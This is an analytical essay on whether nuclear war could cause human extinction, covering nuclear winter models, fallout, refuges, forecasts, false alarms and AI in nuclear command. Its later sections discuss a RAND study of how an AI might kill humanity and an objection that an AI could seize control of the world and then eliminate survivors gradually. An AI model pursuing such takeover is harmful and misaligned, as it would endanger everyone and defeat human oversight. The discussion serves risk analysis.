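If nobody knows how large a risk is, that may be a reason to find out. Economists call the benefit of finding out before making a decision the value of information. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if a danger is real, and the probability that it is real is *p*. Without research, the best anyone can do is choose the cheaper of two options: paying for the precaution or accepting the expected loss. If research settles the question, they pay only when the danger is real. The research is therefore worth

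min(*C*, *p* × *L*) − *p* × *C*

Suppose a precaution costs 10 and the loss it would prevent is 100. If the danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, research into whether it is real is worth 0.09. At 10 percent the research is worth 9, almost as much as the precaution costs. At 90 percent it is worth 1, because people should take the precaution almost regardless of what the research finds. Research is most valuable when the decision is a close call, which is often but not always the case when people know little.

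The formula assumes that research can settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor report that few people changed their minds in the forecasting tournament, even though participants spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money for succeeding. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview. If no evidence could change anyone's decision, the value of information would be zero, however uncertain people were.

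But the participants mainly argued about existing evidence rather than collecting more. Astronomers became less uncertain about asteroids by looking for them. Researchers can likewise measure the soot from large fires, or test how an AI system behaves when someone tries to shut it down. They can't measure how likely the Cold War was to end in nuclear war, because it happened only once. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to fund measurements and experiments, but not another round of guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor may agree. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay critical of their position, they think reducing uncertainty should be one of the main goals of AI policy.

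### Studying extinction differently

*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, calls the growing academic attention to extinction "commendable and overdue" but objects to how the field studies it. In Cremer and Kemp's view, the field's most influential work assumes that people should use technology to become something better than human, that the universe should contain as many happy lives as possible, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. They point out that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years in which people live fairly and sustainably without major technological progress.

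Cremer and Kemp would separate the question of how humanity might die out from the ethics of what future it should have. Because hazards interact, they would also have researchers ask how much each event adds to the overall chance of extinction, rather than whether it could kill everyone by itself. For example, if governments were cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and a nuclear war stopped the spraying, rapid warming would follow. This is a better question, but it makes the shortage of evidence worse, because researchers then have to estimate how disasters combine.

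*Democratising Risk* also warns that research on extinction can itself create dangers. The threat of nuclear war helped American governments justify extreme secrecy and give the president sole authority to launch an attack. Bostrom has discussed making everyone wear cameras and microphones so that officials could stop individuals from destroying civilisation with some future technology. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to deliberate about such proposals before governments adopt them. They also want a wider range of people to do the research, because they think diverse groups make fewer mistakes. If they are right about that, the field's faults are a reason to bring in more outside researchers, not to keep it small.

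## Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

If a nuclear war killed everyone, nuclear winter would probably be the main cause. In that scenario, burning cities would lead to famine, and then to a breakdown of society so thorough that even the best-placed survivors could not feed themselves or raise enough children.

In 2021 the US Congress ordered a review of the evidence for this chain, and the National Academies published it in 2025. The review committee found that uncertainty builds up with every link and is especially large for the fires and for how people would react. The committee did no modelling of its own, and Congress had excluded radioactive fallout from the review.

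*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) describes two teams of modellers who disagree about how severe the effects of a nuclear war would be, though neither predicts extinction. Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, expect less soot and milder consequences.

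### Blast and fire

In Xia's largest scenario, 4,400 weapons explode over cities in seven countries and directly kill 360 million people, about 5 percent of the world's population. The National Academies' largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, about half the number that the nine nuclear states had deployed in January 2026. States could bring more out of storage, and the committee accepted that a real war might involve considerably more or fewer warheads than its scenarios. But it thought a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. It also wanted modellers to include targets outside cities.

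Fire matters more than blast for people in other countries. The heat of a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast wave that follows may put out some of those flames, start others, and leave smouldering rubble. If enough fires merge, they can form a firestorm, in which rising hot air pulls in wind from all sides and carries smoke high into the sky. Hiroshima had a firestorm in 1945, but Nagasaki did not. Building materials and fire safety have changed since then, so the fires of the Second World War are a poor guide to how a modern city would burn.

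### Fallout and the cobalt bomb

The scientists who signed the 1955 manifesto were worried about fallout rather than smoke. The heavier radioactive particles come down within about a day, and the finest spread around the world. But the fallout from an ordinary nuclear weapon loses most of its strength quickly. A rough rule for the first few months is

dose rate after *t* hours ≈ dose rate after 1 hour × *t*^(−1.2)

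If the dose rate from fallout is 1,000 units one hour after the explosion, it falls to about 100 after 7 hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. People who spend those two weeks behind thick walls avoid most of the radiation. The remaining radiation can cause cancers for decades, but most people would live long enough to have children.

The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon estimates that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture he gave at Stanford. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could, by his estimate, kill ten times as many as the explosions, "approaching the population of the planet".

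In a radio discussion in February 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard warned that it would soon be possible to build a hydrogen bomb that killed everyone on Earth by making fallout far more dangerous. The bomb would have a casing of a suitable element, such as cobalt. Ordinary cobalt absorbs neutrons from the explosion and turns into cobalt-60, which gives off penetrating gamma rays. Cobalt-60 takes 5.3 years to lose half its strength, so two weeks in a cellar would not be long enough for it to decay. After 53 years, about a thousandth of it would be left.

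The basic arithmetic supports Szilard. The Earth's surface covers 510 million square kilometres, so 510 tonnes of cobalt-60, spread perfectly evenly, would put one gram on each square kilometre. Someone who stayed outdoors would receive very roughly 3 sieverts in the first year. About 4 sieverts received at once kills around half of those who get no treatment, but the same dose spread over a year is less deadly. Szilard allowed for several times as much cobalt-60 and estimated that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would supply enough neutrons.

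The practical objections are the weapon's size and how evenly its dust would spread. If all that hydrogen fused, it would release nearly 40,000 megatons, about twice the total Schell gave for the world's arsenals in 1982. *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us*, a medical journal editorial, gives the power of today's warheads as equivalent to 146,605 Hiroshima bombs, which is roughly 2,200 megatons. The chemist James Arnold checked Szilard's claim in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later in 1950. He agreed that such a weapon could kill most people, but thought it would be immensely heavy and was unsure the dust would spread evenly. Rain and wind would leave much less dust in some places than in others, and survivors could take shelter or move to the places with less.

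No country is known to have built a cobalt bomb of this kind. Of all nuclear weapons, it comes closest to being able to kill everyone by radiation alone, but someone would have to build it more or less for that purpose, at huge expense.

### How much soot would rise

Nuclear winter depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Rain removes smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay there for years. The amount that gets there is roughly

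area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of soot that reaches the stratosphere

Scientists are unsure about all five factors, and errors in them multiply. If each were half what a modeller assumed, the soot would be 1/32 of the estimate, or about 3 percent.

The last factor is the most disputed. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and takes the soot with it. Scientists observed this after forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, when smoke rose high into the stratosphere, travelled around the world and stayed up for many months. This is good evidence that the process is real. However, forests burn differently from cities, and the smoke contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot. Xia's largest scenario has 150 million tonnes, at least 7,500 times as much.

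Reisner's team simulated the fires from a war in which India and Pakistan use 100 small weapons, and found that too little soot reached the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. In 2019, Toon and two other researchers objected, among other things, that the simulated target, based on a suburb of Atlanta, had much less to burn than a crowded South Asian city. Even if Reisner's team was right about that war, its result does not show what would happen if thousands of larger weapons hit cities in America, Europe, Russia and China.

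Xia's team took six amounts of soot from earlier work and calculated what each would do to the climate and the food supply, without simulating the fires themselves. Reisner's estimate of how much soot would rise and Xia's estimates of what each amount would do could therefore both be right. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds broad agreement that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially, but scientists disagree about whether that much would get there.

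Ross, a historian, also points out that university scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly criticised those predictions. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in the outcome, because a country that could freeze and starve itself by attacking first has less use for a first-strike force. But scientists who favour disarmament have an interest in predicting severe cooling. Independent measurements of how cities burn would help because of these motives. It would also help if the two groups worked together, but Ross says the weapons laboratories don't collaborate with the university scientists.

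At the launch of the National Academies' review, the committee said that researchers should concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That is sensible for military planners, who need to know what a likely war would do, but less helpful for studying extinction, because a likely war would almost certainly leave survivors, and any danger to the whole species lies in the extreme cases.

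### Cold and darkness

In Xia's scenarios, the average air temperature over the world's cropland falls by up to 1.5°C with 5 million tonnes of soot, and by up to 14.8°C with 150 million. The cooling peaks within two years and lasts for more than ten. During the last ice age, 20,000 years ago, the planet as a whole was about 5°C colder than today, though this comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat because land cools more than sea.

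Cooling after a nuclear war would come on much faster than the ice age that people survived, and people now depend on wheat and rice. The National Academies stress that sudden cooling would give people and other species little time to adapt. The oceans might stay cold for decades after the smoke had cleared, and spreading snow and ice could reflect enough sunlight to keep the planet cold for much longer. How long the cold lasts may matter more for extinction than how cold it gets, since a community can live on stored food and livestock for a year or two but not for thirty. Damage to the ozone layer would also let through more ultraviolet light.

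Toon compares nuclear winter to the aftermath of the asteroid strike 66 million years ago, when about 75 percent of known species died out. He says the two are physically similar, but the asteroid's effects were more extreme. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, draws a reassuring conclusion from the same comparison in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He writes that even warheads aimed at the places with the most to burn could not produce as much ash as the asteroid did.

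Researchers disagree about whether people could survive such an asteroid. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite Ord, who considers an impact of that size an extinction threat, and another scholar who thinks some populations would survive it. If people could survive the asteroid, they could presumably survive a nuclear winter, which would be milder, and some might survive a nuclear winter even if the asteroid would kill everyone. The comparison doesn't support the editorial's claim that a fraction of today's arsenal could cause "a severe mass extinction event", and a mass extinction of other species might not include humans.

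### Famine

Xia and her colleagues fed the results of a climate model into models of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat) and of ocean fisheries. They assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year, so they looked at how much food would be available in the second. They also assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat half of the grain livestock normally eat. Each country would give as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day, the assumed minimum a person needs, and everyone else would get nothing.

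| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Explosive force of each | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 | 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 | 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 | 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
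| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. With 250 weapons, the number of people without food more than doubles if each weapon is 100 kilotons rather than 15. If the world shared its food equally, wasted none of it at home and ate the grain it now gives to animals, everyone could survive even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Sharing would not be enough in the last row, where calories from crops fall by about 90 percent.

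The food in the last row would keep only about 1.4 billion people alive. Xia's team used figures from 2010, when the countries in the study had 6.7 billion people. Because food limits survival in this calculation, adding more people to the world would mostly add to the deaths. People often overlook this when they subtract 5 billion deaths from today's population of about 8 billion and conclude that 3 billion would survive.

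The estimate leaves out things that would make the famine worse. Farmers would have less fuel and fertiliser, and radiation and ultraviolet light could damage crops. The crop model also leaves out killing frosts and the loss of pollinating insects. Other omissions make the estimate too high. Farmers could plant hardier crops or move to warmer land, and as people died, there would be fewer to feed. People could also eat foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, or protein from bacteria that live on methane. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether such foods could provide balanced diets after 150 million tonnes of soot, but its results depend on how much industry, energy supply and trade would survive.

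### The breakdown of society

Other systems would fail alongside the food supply. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could set off successive failures in water, power, trade and finance, because these systems are closely linked and designed for efficiency rather than resilience. Governments would be overwhelmed when people most needed them. The National Academies expect panic, hoarding and mass displacement, but note that connections between countries could help people recover as well as spread the damage.

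A breakdown of trade is the hardest link to model, and the one where the death toll and the risk of extinction are most likely to diverge. It is deadliest in cities, which can't feed themselves, and does least harm to people who grow or catch their own food, so it could add billions of deaths without adding much to the chance that everyone dies. The exception is a wealthy refuge that grows plenty of food but needs imported diesel to harvest and transport it.

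### From billions of survivors to none

To leave only 10,000 people out of 8 billion, a war would have to kill 99.9999 percent of humanity. That is like killing 90 percent of people, then 90 percent of the survivors, and so on for almost six rounds. In Xia's worst case, about 80 percent of people die, which is less than the first round.

Ten thousand people might well be enough for humanity to survive. Biologists call the smallest population with a good chance of lasting a long time the minimum viable population. Very small groups die out through inbreeding, accidents, or a run of children of the same sex. An old rule of thumb is that a species needs about 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and about 500 to keep its genetic variety in the long term. If only a tenth of the population counts as breeding, 500 breeders means 5,000 people. Fewer may be enough,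 since the Polynesians who first settled New Zealand probably numbered in the hundreds. But they had canoes, crops and skills suited to the life they planned to lead, which survivors from a modern city might lack.

If a population of 10,000 survivors grew by 1 percent a year, it would reach a million in about 460 years and 8 billion in less than 1,400. But the survivors would have to live close enough together to find partners. Five hundred groups of 20 people, each unaware of the others, would be in much more danger than a single town of 10,000.

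The survivors would not be a random sample of humanity, so whether the last communities would die depends much more on conditions in the best places than on the average death rate. Australia and New Zealand are the obvious candidates, because most of the likely targets are in the Northern Hemisphere, the south would have slightly less smoke, and the surrounding oceans would lose heat slowly. In Xia's largest scenario, most countries can feed less than a quarter of their people, but Australia does much better because its wheat harvest holds up. The model may overestimate that harvest, since the team modelled only spring wheat and assumed that other wheat would respond the same way.

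*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* considers how New Zealand could feed itself through nuclear winters of different severity if all its trade stopped, including trade with Australia. The calculation excludes food already awaiting export, mostly milk powder and frozen meat, because those stocks would run out. The country would at least begin with a large surplus of food.

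Australia and New Zealand could still fail as refuges. Australia is an American ally that hosts American military facilities, so an enemy might attack it. Xia and her colleagues also expect both countries to receive refugees from Asia and elsewhere. But the two countries have more than 30 million people between them. Even if 99.9 percent of them died, more than 30,000 would be left, and other people would probably survive on other islands and coasts.

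How reassuring this is depends on whether the refuges would fail independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 isolated communities and each has an 80 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are unrelated, the chance that all 20 die out is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent. But if the darkness is so long and deep that each has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance rises to 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. Local problems such as a bad harvest, a civil war or a lack of seeds are therefore unlikely to cause extinction, but a problem that every community faces at once could. Cold and darkness are the obvious possibilities, though Schell's worry that scientists had missed other effects applies here too.

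A second disaster could also kill the survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. A country at war might also release an engineered disease. A devastated world could not organise a mission to deflect an asteroid. They add that total extinction remains "a very high bar", even for several threats combined.

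### The arsenals of the 1980s

The number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, nearly six times the present number, and the total explosive force of the world's arsenals in 1982 was around nine times what it is now. So although a war today would probably leave survivors, the same may not have been true in 1983, when Sagan warned that everyone might die.

More warheads would not have produced proportionally more soot, because each city can burn only once. Once smoke is thick enough, adding more blocks little extra sunlight. Fallout would have increased more nearly in proportion to the size of the war, and might have reached many places that would escape it today. Ross notes that the large studies that followed the first warnings of nuclear winter predicted less severe freezing than the most extreme early estimates, but still predicted a global catastrophe. The Southern Hemisphere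 had the same advantages in 1983 as it has now. A war with those arsenals would have been more likely to cause extinction than a war today, but the main reasons to expect survivors would still have applied.

### What recent assessments conclude

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician at RAND to test the hypothesis that there is no scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change to kill everyone. They concluded in 2025 that even an AI controlling all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably fail, because people are too numerous and widely scattered, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

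The other two methods looked more dangerous. A combination of engineered diseases could perhaps kill nearly everyone it reached, although the attacker would still struggle to reach isolated communities. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places near the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet too hot to live on. These gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, compared with about a decade for soot.

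One objection to RAND's approach is that an AI would not need to kill everyone in a single attack. It could first take control of the world, which might require relatively few deaths, and then kill the remaining people gradually, by any means it chose. This is a serious objection to any general reassurance about AI, but it does not show that nuclear war could kill everyone, since something else would have to kill the survivors. Vermeer similarly says that an AI would have to keep acting after society had started to collapse.

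A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* reached a more worrying conclusion in October 2026. Its 35 experts identified 17 major threats to health over the next 75 years, and said that two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, carry a risk of extinction. Lay (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI threaten end of humanity*, reports that the commission considers both outcomes unlikely. The commission says nuclear war could cause extinction through a famine brought on by particles that block sunlight. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, it says that such a famine "would affect all regions of the world". Xia's results support that statement, but a famine can affect every region without killing everyone in any of them.

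The commission's main measure is years of healthy life lost. This is useful for comparing nuclear war with smoking or air pollution, but much less useful for distinguishing extinction from near-extinction. If only people now alive count, a war that killed 99.99 percent of them would score almost the same as one that killed them all.

A United Nations panel of 21 scientists will report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war from the local to the planetary, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. It will cover radiation, which the National Academies had to leave out. At the panel's first meeting, Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, said he hoped it would show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). He said this before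 the panel had done its work, so it isn't a finding. Alan Robock, a well-known nuclear winter researcher and co-author of Xia's paper, was more restrained at a meeting in April 2026, where he said starvation could kill "most of humanity", according to Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026).

### Forecasts

Several groups have put numbers on the risk of extinction. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008. Ord published his own estimates in 2020. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting ordinary events, tried to persuade one another. The table gives the median answers from the survey and the tournament beside Ord's estimates:

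| Forecasters | Period | Nuclear war | AI | Engineered diseases | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | By 2100 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Next 100 years | 0.1% | 10% | 3% | 17% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | By 2100 | 0.07% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Specialists, 2022 | By 2100 | 0.55% | 3% | 1% | 6% |

The rows measure slightly different things. Ord's figures include collapses without recovery, and the tournament counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. The specialists' figure for each cause comes from experts on that cause. All the figures involve a good deal of guesswork, and Ord said he was only trying to get the order of magnitude right.

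The groups' estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of almost 20, but all of the groups think AI is several times more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Nuclear war makes up less than a tenth of the total in every row. The superforecasters are unusual in rating nuclear war as a more likely cause of extinction than engineered diseases.

The estimates for nuclear war combine the chance of a war with the chance that it kills everyone, and these need separating to judge what the weapons can do. The tournament also asked about a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The superforecasters gave this a 4 percent chance, and the specialists 8 percent. Dividing one figure by the other gives a rough estimate of the chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction:

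superforecasters: 0.074% / 4% ≈ 1 in 54

specialists: 0.55% / 8% ≈ 1 in 15

These results are approximate, because the ratio of two medians isn't generally the median of the individual ratios. They also seem high, given how many people could probably feed themselves in Australia and New Zealand. Some forecasters may have imagined a war that also involved engineered diseases, or allowed for the climate models being badly wrong. Others may have had trouble estimating very small probabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect forecasters do. But even the specialists' figure implies a 93 percent chance that humanity would survive a nuclear war that killed at least 800 million people.

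## Does it matter that people must decide to use nuclear weapons?

A second reason for discounting nuclear weapons, under the absence-of-threat explanation, is that they do nothing until people decide to fire them. But the need for a human decision may be less reassuring than it seems, because an extinction could be unintended or unstoppable even if no machine chose it.

### Wars that nobody meant to start

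Leaders who started a nuclear war on purpose could cause a worldwide famine they never intended. Leaders could also start a nuclear war by mistake.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 in the western Atlantic and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Their crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was stiflingly hot and out of contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, a radio-intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Savitsky then calmed down. He surfaced after talking to two other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff.

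Orlov described a conversation, though popular accounts describe a vote of three officers in which only Arkhipov refused to fire. Some other veterans of the voyage have doubted that Savitsky gave the order. Arkhipov thought the danger came after the submarine surfaced, when American planes fired their guns close to it and the captain could easily have taken this for an attack.

The American false alarms are better documented. On 9 November 1979, screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed data from an exercise into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellite and radar data and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused two more alarms. The system constantly sent out test messages reporting zero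 missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

On 26 September 1983, new Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

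Petrov, who is famous as the man who saved the world, was responsible for reporting attacks and had no authority to launch anything. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have acted on one source of data. Russia has an interest in saying so, but Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on its nuclear forces, also doubts that the satellite warning alone would have led to a launch.

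How close the world came to war in 1983 depends on what other people would have done. If Petrov's superiors had a 1 in 5 chance of believing a mistaken report from him, and the leadership then had a 1 in 5 chance of ordering a launch, the report would have carried a 1 in 25 chance of war. If everyone above him would simply have passed it on, war would have been nearly certain. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

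Human judgement was a safeguard in these cases. A computer programmed to retaliate as soon as the warning system reported an attack would have started a war in 1979, 1980 and 1983. But people also caused some of the danger, since a person loaded the exercise data.

In any of these incidents, a person who decided to launch would have wrongly believed that the enemy had attacked first. So although people must decide to use nuclear weapons, a nuclear war could start without anyone wanting one, let alone wanting the end of humanity.

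### The Doomsday Machine

The American strategist Herman Kahn considered what would happen if people made the decision in advance and gave up the power to change it. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only purpose was to destroy all human life. A computer would monitor hundreds of sensors across the United States. If it detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the country, it would set off the device, and nobody could intervene.

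Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. His Doomsday Machine is very frightening and inexorable, because a computer would set it off automatically, whereas a president might lose his nerve. Kahn rejected the machine because nobody could control it. Any deterrent can fail through a misunderstanding or a reckless ruler, and with this one "a failure kills too many people and kills them too automatically". With an ordinary nuclear arsenal, people can still stop firing after the first city is destroyed.

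He thought this raised an awkward question about real policy. If it was unacceptable to risk the lives of all three billion people then alive to deter an attack, how many lives was it acceptable to risk?

A Doomsday Machine would be unstoppable in the sense that matters here, and it would not need artificial intelligence, because its computer would only have to count to five. The difficult part is the device that kills everyone, for which Szilard's cobalt bomb is the obvious candidate. Humanity could therefore have automated the decision decades before advanced AI, but it may never have had a weapon that would have made doing so fatal to the species.

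### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built something closer to Kahn's computer than to his bomb. Its leaders feared that American missiles might kill them before they could order a counterattack. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985 to make sure that the country could still retaliate. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. In outline, it worked like this:

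1. In a crisis, the leadership would activate the system and give permission in advance for a launch.
2. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, tremors and radiation.
3. The system would check whether it could still communicate with the military leadership.
4. If it could not, a few duty officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch.
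5. If they used it, special rockets would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

On this account, people had to decide at the beginning and again near the end. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership balked at it. Outsiders can't inspect the system, and accounts differ over how much of it is automatic. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service.

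The officers in the bunker are less of a safeguard than they seem, because they would have very little information, orders that favoured launching, and good reason to believe that their country had just been destroyed. But Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. Leaders who received a doubtful warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that someone would retaliate even if they died. If he was right, a partly automatic system could be safer than one that required frightened leaders to decide within minutes.

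Perimeter would have affected the risk of extinction mainly by making a large retaliation more likely once the leaders were dead. It fired ordinary missiles, so it would not have made a war any deadlier per warhead.

### The last decision

Even without such a system, a nuclear war becomes unstoppable in stages. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, but people could still decide not to fire the next one. A war that stopped after 100 weapons would put much less soot into the stratosphere than one that continued to 4,400, so human decisions affect how severe a nuclear winter is until the firing ends. After that, the cooling would continue whatever people decided, and survivors could only adapt to it, because nobody knows how to remove millions of tonnes of soot from the stratosphere.

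### Weapons that choose

The effects of nuclear weapons can be unintended and unstoppable, but the weapons don't choose their targets or decide to start a war. Even a fully automatic Perimeter would have carried out a plan that people had already made.

Self-direction comes in degrees, though, and simple forms of it are older than the atomic bomb. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke point out that militaries have used self-steering weapons since the Second World War, when torpedoes homed in on the sound of ships. Dozens of countries have defended their warships with guns that can shoot down missiles without a human operator. Harari therefore overstates the contrast between AI and all earlier tools if he means any machine that selects an action. His claim makes more sense if it is about machines that can make plans and revise them in unfamiliar situations.

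Governments have begun to say that they will keep AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A section of the United States' 2025 defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The section states a policy but contains no ban or penalty.

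In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser said this was the first time the two countries had made the statement (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). It is a political commitment, not a treaty. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step and say that much work remains.

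By late 2026 the commitments had become broader, but not much more precise. According to the American treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must not be fought. Their declaration doesn't mention AI, according to Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026).

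A stricter American rule was still a proposal. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the draft would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The House passed its own defence bill in July, but the full Senate had not taken up the committee's version by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both defence bills expire if Congress doesn't enact a final version before 3 January 2027.

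A person can be formally in charge of a nuclear launch and have almost no influence over it in practice. An officer who has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation takes a "positive human action" by pressing the button, but has little time to judge whether the recommendation is right. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into working safeguards.

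AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that governments will not hand the launch decision to machines. Politicians, especially authoritarian rulers, don't like to give up important decisions. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making. Armies want AI mainly to find and hit moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear weapons are usually for large targets that planners chose long ago.

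This argument is persuasive about peacetime, but Perimeter is a reason not to assume it always holds. Soviet leaders considered automatic retaliation because they feared they would be dead when the time came to decide. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discuss why Russia needs an automated chain of command more than the United States does.

AI Frontiers focuses more on the risk that technology will rush the people who decide. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response. Missiles that glide and manoeuvre can get much closer before radar detects them, which could leave less than ten minutes. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 ended harmlessly because people had time to doubt them, and a rule that a human must decide doesn't protect that time.

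### What the decision changes

As in Schell's argument, extinction requires that a war start, that it become very large, and that its effects kill everyone. Human decisions affect the first two steps much more than the third. If an arsenal could kill everyone, it could do so whether someone launched it deliberately or a faulty chip set it off.

The need for a human decision affects how worried people should be about nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show that the weapons weren't worth studying. There would be less reason to study the effects of a nuclear war if people were extremely unlikely to start one, but the incidents of 1962 to 1983 give no grounds for such confidence. They don't prove that war was likely, because checks worked every time, but they show that sensible people could come to consider firing for reasons that turned out to be false.

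A danger that depends on human decisions may even be a better subject for research than one that doesn't, because people can reduce it by changing what they do. Scholars in 1900 could do nothing about an asteroid, but officials who study a false alarm can change the procedure that caused it. After the 1979 alarm, the American military built a separate facility for testing its warning software. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled.

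The need for a human decision to use nuclear weapons doesn't seem to have stopped researchers from studying them. Maas and colleagues describe a wave of study and activism about nuclear catastrophe that began long before anyone used the term "existential risk", though how much of it dealt with extinction is a separate question.

### Hunting down the survivors

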